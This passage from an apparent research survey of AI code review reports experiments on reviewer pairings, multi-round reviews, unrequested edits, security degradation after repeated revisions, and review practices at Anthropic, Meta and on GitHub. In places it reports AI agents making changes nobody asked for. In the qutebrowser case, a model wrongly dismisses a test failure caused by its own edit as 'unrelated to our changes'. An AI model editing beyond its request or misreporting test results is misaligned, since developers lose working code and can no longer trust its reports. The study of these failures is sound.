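Two experiments tested different pairings on short programs and counted how many programs worked after revision, so their results reflect both the reviewer's judgement and the quality of the edits. In *Review Beats Planning*, Miller (2026) paired Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a code specialist, with Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model. In one arrangement, the reasoning model wrote a plan and the specialist followed it. In the other, the specialist wrote a program, the reasoning model looked for bugs, and the specialist revised it if the review found any. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without running any tests along the way.

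| Arrangement | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Code specialist alone | 78.0 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning model alone | 84.1 | – |
| Plan, then code | 75.6 | – |
| Code, then review | 87.8 | 69.8 |

Review added 9.8 percentage points on HumanEval+ and 2.3 on MBPP+. Miller attributes the difference to the instructions. HumanEval+ problems come with detailed descriptions and examples, while MBPP+ problems usually have a one-line description and a single test. A reviewer plausibly needs a clear statement of what the code should do. In the `parse_duration` example, the user's complaint did not say whether "0h90m" was valid, so the reviewer had to guess. But the two benchmarks also contain different problems, and the experiment did not vary the instructions for the same problem.

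Miller also had the reasoning model write extra examples and edge cases before reviewing. This did not improve the MBPP+ score, perhaps because the model was only adding its own guesses about what the user wanted. Skipping review when the instructions lacked detail did not help either.

The 9.8-point gain overstates the value of review. The reasoning model alone scored 84.1%, so the combination solved only six more of the 164 problems than that model did. Even that comparison favours review, because Miller switched on the model's extended reasoning when it reviewed but not when it wrote programs alone. The comparison with planning is also uneven. Seven of the 15 programs that planning broke lacked an import, a line that loads code from a library, whereas in the review arrangement the specialist received a list of the imports it could use.

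*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested every pairing of two more recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on contest-style programming problems. It counted the failing programs the reviewer fixed and the working programs it broke.

| Writer | Reviewer | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
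| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

Claude was better than GPT-5.5 at writing code for these problems. Having GPT-5.5 review Claude's code left significantly fewer working programs than no review, and having Claude review its own code made no net difference. GPT-5.5's code improved with either reviewer, and its own review gave most of the improvement that Claude's did. The results do not support a general rule that another model should always do the review. If a developer's best model already writes the code, letting a weaker model edit it could make the results worse.

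### Reviews over many rounds

When an agent revises its patch after a review, the next reviewer must work out which defects remain. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, tested models on this task with MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 review tasks from pull requests in which people reviewed each other's code. At each round, a model received the current changes and the discussion so far. It had to list the defects that human reviewers had raised and label each as new, still open, resolved or reopened.

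The table shows F1 scores for finding defects, as percentages, for four of the seven models, along with the average for all seven. Round 1 is missing because there was no earlier discussion.

| Model | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 54 | 53 | 52 | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60 | 57 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60 | 56 | 54 | 49 | 33 |
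| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53 | 54 | 47 | 34 | 33 |
| **Average of all seven** | 52 | 49 | 46 | 45 | 37 |

Scores generally fell as the discussion grew, though not at every step. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 62% in round 7. Scores for the last few rounds are unreliable because about 85% of tasks had only three to five rounds. Pull requests that need ten rounds may also be harder to review for reasons unrelated to the length of the discussion.

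Programmers who examined the false alarms found that in 32.5% of them, the model had reported a fault again as new after the author had already fixed it. Another 27.8% were suggestions or speculative worries presented as defects, and 22.4% arose because the model didn't know the project's conventions. Among the missed defects, 25.1% were faults that the model stopped tracking before anyone had fixed them. In another 15.2%, the model assumed that a partial fix had solved the whole problem.

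These mistakes resemble the bug that returned when Gao and colleagues gave a model an outdated error trace. A harness could reduce them by keeping a list of findings and their current status, so that the model doesn't have to reconstruct it from the conversation. Zheng and colleagues did not test this. Their scores are also a poor measure of whether a patch works, since only about 35% of the listed defects affected the program's behaviour. The rest were issues such as naming, layout, structure and missing tests.

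### A second check that can only delete findings

A second check can remove false alarms instead of looking for more faults. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Alibaba that does this. The tool assigns a separate agent to each changed file, and these agents can search the rest of the project before writing comments. The same model then receives only that file's code changes and the list of comments. It may delete comments, but it cannot add or rewrite any.

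The model should delete a comment only if the changes themselves contradict it. A comment that depends on code in another file should stay, because the first agent may have seen evidence that is not available to the second check. If the software cannot read the model's answer, it keeps every comment. This step cannot add false alarms or recover faults that the first agent missed, but it can delete valid findings.

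Li and colleagues tested the whole OpenCodeReview system on 200 pull requests with 1,505 review comments that experts had checked. Using Claude Opus 4.6, OpenCodeReview made 889 comments, 34% of which matched the experts' list. Claude Code's review command, using the same model, made 5,980 comments, 7% of which matched, but it found 29% of the listed issues, compared with OpenCodeReview's 20%. With Claude Opus 4.8, the two systems found similar shares of the issues, 12.7% and 11.7%, while 38% of OpenCodeReview's comments matched the list, compared with 16% of Claude Code's.

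It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the deletion step, because OpenCodeReview also uses different search tools, fixed rules for choosing files and separate checklists for different types of code. The researchers did not run it without the deletion step. The deletion step would probably not have caught the false alarm about `parse_duration`, because the evidence against it was in other parts of the library, which the second check would not have seen.

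## Experiments on whole projects: useful fixes and unrequested changes

In a whole project, an agent that acts on a review can damage code unrelated to the original task. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports an experiment in which one agent wrote a patch, another reviewed it and a third fixed what the reviewer found. Imbue, an AI company, makes Vet, one of the two reviewers in the experiment.

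### Separate agents to write, review and fix

Imbue ran the three agents on SWE-Bench Pro tasks from two Python projects, the server configuration tool Ansible and the web browser qutebrowser. The first agent had up to an hour to write a patch in Claude Code. The reviewer was either Vet or Anthropic's hosted review service. The fixer then started a new session with the patch and the reviewer's findings, but without the earlier conversations or the hidden tests. Imbue ran the tests on each patch four times and kept the lowest score, so a patch that passed only some of the time counted as failing.

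Reviewing and fixing made no statistically significant difference to the mean score. In more than 70% of trials, the patch passed the same number of hidden tests as before. An experiment of this size could still have missed a modest gain or loss.

Review clearly helped with one Ansible task, which was to let the firewall module match stored sets of network addresses. The first patch passed 22 of 23 tests. Anthropic's reviewer reported two problems, and the patch passed all 23 tests after the fixer addressed them. Imbue repeated the fixing step with a stronger model (Claude Opus) and a weaker one (Claude Sonnet), using both long and short versions of the review with each. All four combinations succeeded.

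In a qutebrowser task, by contrast, the review led Sonnet to break a working patch. The browser scaled percentages wrongly when it read certain colour values, and Opus wrote a fix that passed every test. Vet flagged only the lack of new tests. Sonnet added some, but it also rewrote the rounding calculation, which nobody had asked for. When Sonnet ran the project's tests, one failed because of the new rounding, but Sonnet dismissed the failure as "unrelated to our changes". Running the same test on Opus's original patch would have shown that it passed before Sonnet's changes.

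### What happened to correct patches

To isolate the damage caused by review, Imbue had Vet review 15 patches that already passed every test. Vet reported problems in eight. Six of those findings were requests for more tests, and two concerned real or possible errors in the code. After the fixers acted on the findings, one of the 15 patches was worse.

That is a breakage rate of about 7%, but with so few patches the true rate could be from under 1% to about 32%. At 7%, if an agent is right 80% of the time, the review would have to repair about 27% of its wrong patches to offset the correct ones it breaks.

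Imbue also measured how much the fixers changed in 64 trials on 16 tasks. The full reviews came from Anthropic's service and explained the reasoning behind each finding. They were more than 6,000 characters long, while the summaries were under 1,000.

| Fixer | Review | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
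| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

Sonnet changed more than twice as much code with the full review, while Opus changed about the same amount with either. A few very large edits account for much of the difference. If the trials were evenly divided, removing Sonnet's largest edit would lower its average with full reviews to about 26 lines.

One of the largest losses came from a full review. Opus had rewritten the way Ansible works with SELinux, a Linux security system, and its patch passed 16 of 17 tests. The reviewer found a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. With the summary, Sonnet fixed all three by changing four lines, and the score stayed at 16. With the full review, it restructured the code across eight files, and the score fell to 8. The patch now failed all nine tests of the requested change, though it passed the one older test it had previously failed. According to Imbue,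 the long analysis gave Sonnet enough material to devise its own approach, which was wrong. An all-or-nothing score would have counted the patch as wrong even before the review, so the drop from 16 to 8 would not add to the breakage rate.

### Permission to skip a finding

The fixer's original instruction was to fix the issues in the review. Imbue also tried softer instructions, such as to fix an issue only "when you are confident the fix is correct", or to skip any issue it might not be able to fix safely. All the softer versions reduced Sonnet's unrequested changes and eliminated its worst regressions, and their exact wording made little difference. Opus behaved much the same with the original and softer instructions.

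A likely reason is that the original instruction did not allow the fixer to skip a finding. In the SELinux case, it had to attempt the memory leak as well as the typing error, and difficult findings tend to need the largest and least certain edits. A fixer that can skip findings can correct the typing error, remove the unused code and leave the leak for a person. This should lower the breakage rate, but it may also lower the repair rate, because some of the skipped findings will be real faults. Deciding what to skip also depends on the model's confidence, which is a poor guide to whether a whole patch is correct, though recognising that a particular edit is risky may be easier.

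Imbue's results don't apply directly to self-review. In both of the damaging cases, a weaker model edited a stronger model's work, whereas in self-review the same model writes and edits the code. The small edits by Opus suggest that a strong model reviewing itself might do less damage. Imbue also has a commercial interest in review, and its article recommends more of it, although the main result does little to promote its product. Some of the score changes may also be misleading, because OpenAI found faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

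### Kinds of unrequested change

Unrequested changes are not always bad. The table gives examples based on the `parse_duration` function.

| Kind of change | Example | Useful when | Harmful when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests | Check that "90m" gives 90 | They protect behaviour the user wants | They enforce the agent's wrong guess about what the user wants |
| Refactoring | Replace the text pattern with a hand-written parser | The old structure prevents a sound fix | It disturbs working code that few tests cover |
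| Defensive code | Return 0 whenever the text is invalid | Bad input is likely and the project has an agreed response to it | It hides errors that other code needs to detect |
| Wider fix | Correct a similar function elsewhere | Both functions have the same fault | Other code relies on how the second function works now |
| Altered behaviour | Reject "0h90m" | The old behaviour was clearly a mistake | Users depend on it |

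One edit can belong to several of these kinds. Sonnet's new rounding calculation may have been an attempt at refactoring, which should leave behaviour unchanged, but it altered the result.

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, list further ways patches grow, including rewriting whole functions, duplicating tools the project already has, and adding cosmetic edits. They compared successful patches from 28 systems with the developers' own fixes for the same tasks. Systems that revised their patches over several rounds produced patches averaging 406% larger than the developers', compared with 96% for the other systems. The systems differed in other ways too, so repeated revision may not be the cause. Explicitly telling the model to keep its patch small made little difference, with patches 209% larger than the developers' in systems that did so and 191% larger in systems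 that did not.

### How to count them

A developer can count a review's edits by saving the patch before the review and comparing it with the version afterwards. The simplest measures are the number of lines and files that differ, with tests and documentation counted separately from program code. These counts measure how much more there is to read but not how risky the changes are, since a one-line change to a rounding rule can do more harm than a hundred lines of new tests.

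The developer can then match each block of edits to a finding. In the colour example, the new tests match Vet's request, but the rounding change matches no finding. Counting the unmatched edits gives a minimum number of unrequested changes, because an edit can also match a finding that was a false alarm, as the one that rejects "0h90m" did.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) automated part of this work. Their software removes one block of edits at a time from a finished patch, reruns the tests, and counts the block as unneeded if they still pass. They applied it to 7,660 successful runs by 18 recent models, mostly on SWE-bench Verified.

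On that benchmark, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits, program code 21% and documentation 13%, and the rest were comments and formatting. On DeepSWE, where the tasks mostly add features, program code made up 58% of the extra edits. On average, 11% of the program code blocks in an agent's SWE-bench Verified patch were unneeded, a slightly smaller share than in the developers' patches.

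But a block can matter even if the tests pass without it. The researchers had a model write small scripts to compare how the program behaved with the block, without it, and with the developer's patch instead. Removing a block that the tests didn't require changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases. In 45%, the program behaved more like the developer's version without the block, which suggests an unrequested change. In 36%, it behaved more like the developer's version with the block, so the agent had probably done something useful that the tests missed. When Goel and colleagues counted that 36% as needed, the agents' patches still contained more unneeded code than the developers', 7.5% compared with 3%. This comparison favours the developers because their own patches are the standard.

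Revision was not the main source of unneeded code. About 83% of it came from the steps in which agents first wrote their fixes, and 11% from later revisions. Code written during revision was only slightly more likely to be unneeded, at 29% compared with 25% for first fixes. (Both figures exceed the 11% average per patch because they pool all the blocks, while many patches contain a single block, which always counts as needed.)

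Agents often kept working after their own tests had all passed. Goel and colleagues checked 3,031 such runs and found that 97.3% of the patches would already have passed the benchmark's tests at that point. Later edits fixed the other 83. Only 208 of the already correct patches ended with different program code, since most of the later edits changed only tests, documentation and settings, or cancelled each other out. The researchers studied only runs that ended with a correct patch, so this comparison can't show how often continued editing does harm.

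### Asking an agent to justify its edits

Goel and colleagues also tried a restricted form of self-review. They showed a model the task and its own finished patch, or in some cases a patch by a closely related model, and asked it to justify every block and remove any it couldn't justify. The model could not add or rewrite anything. They compared this with an automatic method that removed a block if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it.

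| Method | Unneeded blocks removed | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model justifies its edits | 35.5% | 65.7% | 1.8% |
| Automatic removal using tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 10.9% |

The model, using its own judgement, missed most of the unneeded code but did much less damage than automatic removal guided by tests. Outside evidence usually makes revision safer, but a passing test shows only that the tested behaviour survived, and the automatic method removed code for behaviour that no test covered. The two rows also come from different sets of patches, because automatic removal was possible for only 2,495 of them.

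All the patches were correct at the start, so the experiment could measure a breakage rate but not a repair rate. The breakage rate was 1.8% for current models on whole projects, though only for a review that deletes code. At that rate, an agent that is right 80% of the time would need to repair a little over 7% of its wrong patches to make up for the correct ones it breaks, and deleting code is unlikely to repair many.

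Letting a model rewrite the patch seems riskier. Luo and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten patches from four coding systems, which had each solved 254 to 359 tasks. Each system lost 29 to 44 of those tasks. They then trained a smaller model for the job on 5,540 examples, including some patches that were already concise and should stay unchanged. A general-purpose agent told to "simplify this" has not had this training. The trained model cut the average patch from 242% larger than the developers' to 4% larger, and in almost every setting the systems solved at least as many tasks as before. They gained the most, up to 42 tasks, when the software kept a shortened patch only if it passed the tests, a rule that prevents any measured loss.

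### Tests that agents write for themselves

Requests for tests were the most common finding on Imbue's correct patches, and tests were the most common extra edit in the patches from SWE-bench Verified. Tests could help by catching mistakes in the current patch or by protecting the project from later ones.

The evidence for the first benefit is weak. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 created new test files for 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because models differ in many other ways, the researchers also changed the instructions for four of the models.

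| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant, though the losses of 9 and 13 tasks could still be real. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because it newly solved 27 tasks and no longer solved 27 others. The tests may not have caused these changes, because the researchers ran each task only once per instruction and agents' results vary from run to run.

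The test files may partly explain the small effect. They had more statements that printed a value than statements that checked one, and the agent has to judge for itself whether a printed value is wrong. Agents could also run the project's existing tests under either instruction.

The evidence for the second benefit is better. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had patched, then checked which tests caught them. The agents' new tests caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught some bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, about 5% of the total. A review pass that adds tests could therefore help the next person who edits the code, even if it doesn't make the current patch more correct.

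### Security after repeated requests to improve code

An unrequested change can leave a program working but easier to attack. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) gave GPT-4o ten code samples that they had checked for security flaws. They had it revise each sample in four series of ten revisions, each series using a different kind of request. The average number of flaws per sample rose from 2.1 after the first round to 6.2 in the last three rounds. Requests for new features led to 158 flaws, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to "improve" the code to 67, and requests for better security to 38. In one series of requests for speed, the first revision removed a check on the size of the data.

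Later work on newer models found smaller increases, but it used a narrower measure. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) first repeated the experiment with GPT-4o on 24 samples. After ten rounds, an automatic scanner gave more security warnings than at the start for 44% of the series. For three other models, they counted only the most serious warnings, and the share was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

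Security scanners miss some of the damage. When asked to simplify some database code, a model deleted the function that checked users' input. The scanner reported nothing new because the remaining code contained no pattern it recognised as dangerous. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 compare the first and last versions of the code. It judged that security had worsened in 12.5% of GPT-5-Nano's series of revisions without safeguards, 10.4% when GPT-5-Nano criticised its own work, and 20.8% when the scanner had to approve each revision. The researchers suggest that the scanner's approval may have encouraged larger changes, but there were few samples and another model judged the results.

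Their own system, which identified important security checks and rejected revisions that removed them, reduced the figure to 2.1%. A simpler precaution would be to tell the reviewer which checks it must not remove.

These experiments required ten rounds of changes whether or not the code needed them. Current models can be good at a different task, a single review aimed at a known type of flaw. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, had agents fill in missing parts of real C and C++ projects that contained similar code elsewhere. Agents wrote secure code 35 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when the researchers asked them to review their own vulnerable code for bugs.

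This is good evidence that a model can recognise a fault in review that it failed to avoid while writing. But the researchers asked only about code with a known flaw, so the 69.9% doesn't measure how many false alarms the model would raise if given the same request for secure code.

### Removing a review step

Kadam's DeepSWE experiment compared the same agent with and without self-critique and found no benefit on average. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports a result that favours review, from an agent workflow that included planning, a plan review and a code review. When the developers restricted the plan review, the cost of a run fell from $2.64 to $2.01 and then $1.86, but the score fell from 43.7% to about 30%.

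The drop is large compared with the difference between two runs of an unchanged version, which scored 23.2% and 27.5%. But this step reviewed the plan before the agent wrote any code, when there was no patch to break, so the result is weak evidence for a pass that edits a finished patch.

### Longer reasoning or more testing tools

The money for a review could instead go towards better first attempts. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, compared 90 runs in which agents built the same web application, a shared board where teams post and move cards. One person scored each version on 14 requirements and, if something failed, described the symptom to the agent and let it try again.

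Some of the agents had Playwright, a tool that let them operate the finished application in a browser and look for faults. Mehta also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model thinks before it acts. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.7, with six runs in each row.

| Reasoning effort | Browser tool | Perfect on the first attempt | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
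| High | No | 2 of 6 | $3.06 |
| High | Yes | 3 of 6 | $4.34 |
| Extra high | No | 6 of 6 | $3.33 |
| Extra high | Yes | 6 of 6 | $5.59 |

The browser tool raised the cost by 42% at high effort and 68% at extra high effort, mainly because the model had to reread a conversation full of screenshots and tool output. The tool had no clear effect on quality, although six runs per row are too few to rule out a small one. Without the tool, the extra reasoning raised the cost by 9%. Including a further set of runs with a prompt about visual design, perfect first attempts rose from 5 of 18 at high effort to 16 of 18 at extra high effort, and the corrections the evaluator had to request fell from 16 to 3.

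The tool may have failed to help because it could not reveal the most common faults. More than half of first-attempt failures across the 90 runs occurred when the evaluator tried to install the application or package it for deployment. An agent clicking through its own working copy would not find those faults, but a test that built the package from scratch might have.

Extra reasoning doesn't always help either. When Mehta gave Opus 4.7 a shorter design prompt, only one of six runs at extra high effort was perfect. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which covers 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks, reports that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of its comparisons. Mehta's study used only one application and one evaluator, and did not assign the settings at random. It supports trying a higher effort setting before paying for another tool, but doesn't establish that more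 reasoning generally works better than review.

### Improvements that hidden tests miss

Imbue argues that test scores understate the value of review. In one qutebrowser patch, the program was supposed to load some version information once and record that it had done so. Vet flagged that the patch never recorded this, so the program would reload the information at every request. The fixer added the missing line. This improved the code, but the score stayed the same because none of the hidden tests checked for the problem.

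Human judgements suggest that patches can pass the tests and still need work. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR had project maintainers judge patches for 95 tasks without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. According to LeadDev, a software news site, the maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the AI patches that passed the tests, depending on the model. They also rejected 32% of the human patches, all of which had passed the tests, so strict reviewing explains only part of the result.

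A review pass could therefore improve patches that already count as correct. Neither experiment shows that it does, because Imbue did not ask maintainers to judge the patches before and after review, and METR did not add a review pass. A reviewer might fix the problems that maintainers object to, or might make the patch longer and add new problems. Hidden tests can also miss damage, as the visible tests did in Kadam's experiment with code-analysis warnings.

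## What teams that use agent review report

Teams that use agent review every day have records of far more changes than any experiment covers, and users depend on those changes. But the records rarely show whether a patch was correct before the review, so teams can't use them to calculate a repair rate or a breakage rate.

### From tests to rollback

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes with two colleagues how a change gets from the author's machine to users:

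1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, a program that looks for common coding mistakes. A second agent then reviews the changes in a fresh context.
2. Once the pull request is open, automatic checks test the code on several platforms and package it for release. Any failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the surviving ones by severity.
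4. A separate security review runs. Open findings from either review block the merge.
5. A classifier estimates the risk of the change and decides whether it needs approval from nobody, one person or two people.
6. A merge queue repeats the checks on the latest version of the project with the change applied.
7. Anthropic's employees use the change first, behind a flag that can switch it off, and other users get it in stages. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems, then fix the change or remove it.

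Step 1 includes the closest equivalent to a self-review pass, and Claude reviews and fixes most changes at least once before a person looks at them. Like the second check in OpenCodeReview, the vote in step 3 can remove false alarms but can't find missed faults. The voters are also instances of Claude, as the developer and blogger paddo points out in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), so they may repeat the mistake of the agent that raised the finding.

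According to paddo's summary, changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure the checks always need a person's approval. The team also turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the reviewer's score improves. This tests whether the reviewer can recognise known faults, but if the test cases include only incidents, a reviewer could score well while raising many false alarms.

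The team says it wants to save people's time without causing more reverts or incidents. It aims for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author.

### What a falling revert rate shows

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. The process evidently handled the extra volume, but the total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the total would have risen by 20%.

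These figures describe the whole process, so they can't isolate the effect of the review step. Reverts could have become rarer over those four months because the tests caught more faults, people rejected more bad changes, the model wrote better code, or some combination of these.

The mix of changes could also have shifted. Suppose a team reverts 10% of its large changes and 1% of its small ones. In June it merges 400 large changes and 600 small ones, and reverts 4.6% of the total. In September it merges 400 large changes and 1,700 small ones, and reverts 2.7%. The share of changes reverted has fallen by 41%, although neither kind of change has become more reliable.

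The post appeared on 15 October, so changes from late September had been in use for only a few weeks. Unless the team tracked every change for the same length of time, the later ones had less time to be reverted. A team that learns to fix faults with a quick follow-up change, or to switch off the faulty code, will also revert less often, even if its patches contain just as many faults.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can review and merge low-risk changes without waiting for a person. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Changes reviewed by RADAR are reverted a third as often as other changes and cause production incidents a fiftieth as often, but the two groups of changes are very different.

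A change qualifies for automatic merging only if a separate model rates its risk as low enough and an AI reviewer is confident that every edit belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code or correcting formatting. Sorting changes with the risk model could by itself produce a large gap in incident rates between the groups. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% would then cause incidents at about a thirteenth of the rate of the riskiest 10%.

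### When the review doesn't stop

One pull request to Claude Code went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, according to paddo and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ also reports that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that existed before the change.

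A reviewer can raise an almost endless number of possible findings about the existing code in a large project, and each round of fixes gives it new code to criticise. At Anthropic's quoted average price for its hosted service, 50 reviews would cost $750 to $1,250. A cap of three reviews limits the cost, but the best cap for another team would depend on how quickly its repair rate falls from round to round.

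paddo has no cap and describes a similar loop in his own work. He kept reviewing a large pull request that handled refunds, and each round turned up more bugs. Many were real, but he suspects that the fixes from previous rounds had introduced some of them.

Some tools now fix review findings by default. In *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) describes a `/ship` command that opens a pull request, reviews it and fixes the findings it judges valid. For up to seven days, it then responds to failed checks, merge conflicts and review comments. The command can reject findings, an option that reduced unrequested changes in Imbue's experiment. Osmani finds this way of working more productive, but that is a personal impression, not a measure of correctness.

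He also recommends saving the code in version control before running a background review that applies its own fixes, because Claude Code's undo command may miss those edits. The saved version also lets the developer see what the review changed.

### How many findings are right

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published in March 2026, gives figures from the company's own use of its hosted review service. After Anthropic introduced the service, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The service reported findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues each, and on 31% of those with fewer than 50, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

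The vendor reported these numbers itself, in an announcement for a product it sells. The increase from 16% to 54% means that more changes receive comments, but it doesn't measure whether fewer faults reach users. The announcement also describes individual faults the review service caught. In one case, a one-line change to a production service would have broken authentication, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed it. In another, the review service found an older bug in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, that wiped stored encryption keys at every sync.

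The figure of less than 1% is hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can rate each finding thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but don't have to. If the figure comes from these ratings and engineers rate only one finding in ten, nearly 10% of the rated findings could be wrong. An engineer who ignores a false alarm without rating it would make the reviewer look more accurate than it is.

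Other counts are much less favourable. paddo reports that about a quarter of his second reviewers' findings were wrong. In the OpenCodeReview experiment, few comments from Claude Code's review command matched the experts' list, though a comment that isn't on the list can still be correct. The experiment tested the command, not the hosted service.

Some companies instead count how many comments developers resolve. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the appliance manufacturer Beko, where developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments. The paper distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault. If a developer acted on the false alarm in the `parse_duration` example and closed the discussion, the comment would count as resolved even though the edit had broken working code.

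### What GitHub records show

Agents now often write and review the same pull request. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests in public GitHub records from January 2024 to April 2026. AI products reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include 4,773 pull requests that received both kinds of review. The number of AI-reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

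GitHub Copilot accounts for 80% of the same-product reviews, while Claude Code reviewed its own work in only 10 of the recorded cases. A same-product review doesn't always use the same model that wrote the code, because one product can use several models. Different products can also share a model.

The researchers also compared how many comments four products left on their own pull requests and on other products' pull requests. The table shows the average number per pull request.

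| Reviewer | Other products' code | Its own product's code |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

Three of the four products commented about 60% more on their own code, though a product that went easy on its own code might be expected to comment less. A few pull requests with very many comments account for much of the difference. The groups also differ in size, programming language and project. The extra comments could therefore come from better reviewing, more false alarms or larger changes.

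People are often absent from the recorded reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 with one, agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both took part in 31%. A person may still have reviewed some of the pull requests that had no recorded review, because a maintainer can read and merge a change without commenting.

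In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in about 30% of each kind. But 26% of their comments on agent-written pull requests were commands to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. These commands count as human participation even if the person never judged the code.

These records measure how much reviewing takes place, not whether the code is correct. Faults that a review misses don't appear in its record, and an edit that breaks untested behaviour may look like a successful response to a comment. Duma and colleagues state that they did not assess code quality, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb warn that the number of comments doesn't show whether a review improved the code.

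*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) counts 88,011 code suggestions from agents on GitHub and 25,673 from people. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb summarise earlier work which found that developers adopt agents' suggestions much less often than people's. This difference is hard to interpret, because developers might be rejecting false alarms, ignoring real faults, or fixing the same problem in another way.

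Public records also leave out private companies. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the survey. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

An agent's review is rarely the final check at these organisations. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Only 22% said their organisation tracks faults that reach production, while 30% said it tracks AI token use. Many of these organisations would find it hard to tell from their records whether agent review makes their code more reliable.

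### Review speed and quality

Teams disagree about whether AI makes reviews faster. In the LeadDev survey, 38% of respondents said review had become slower since they adopted AI coding tools, and 25% said it had become faster. Larger and more frequent pull requests could explain some of the delay.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers acted on many of the automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average. The paper also cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor issues but didn't increase the number of serious issues they found. The reviews didn't save them time or make them more confident.

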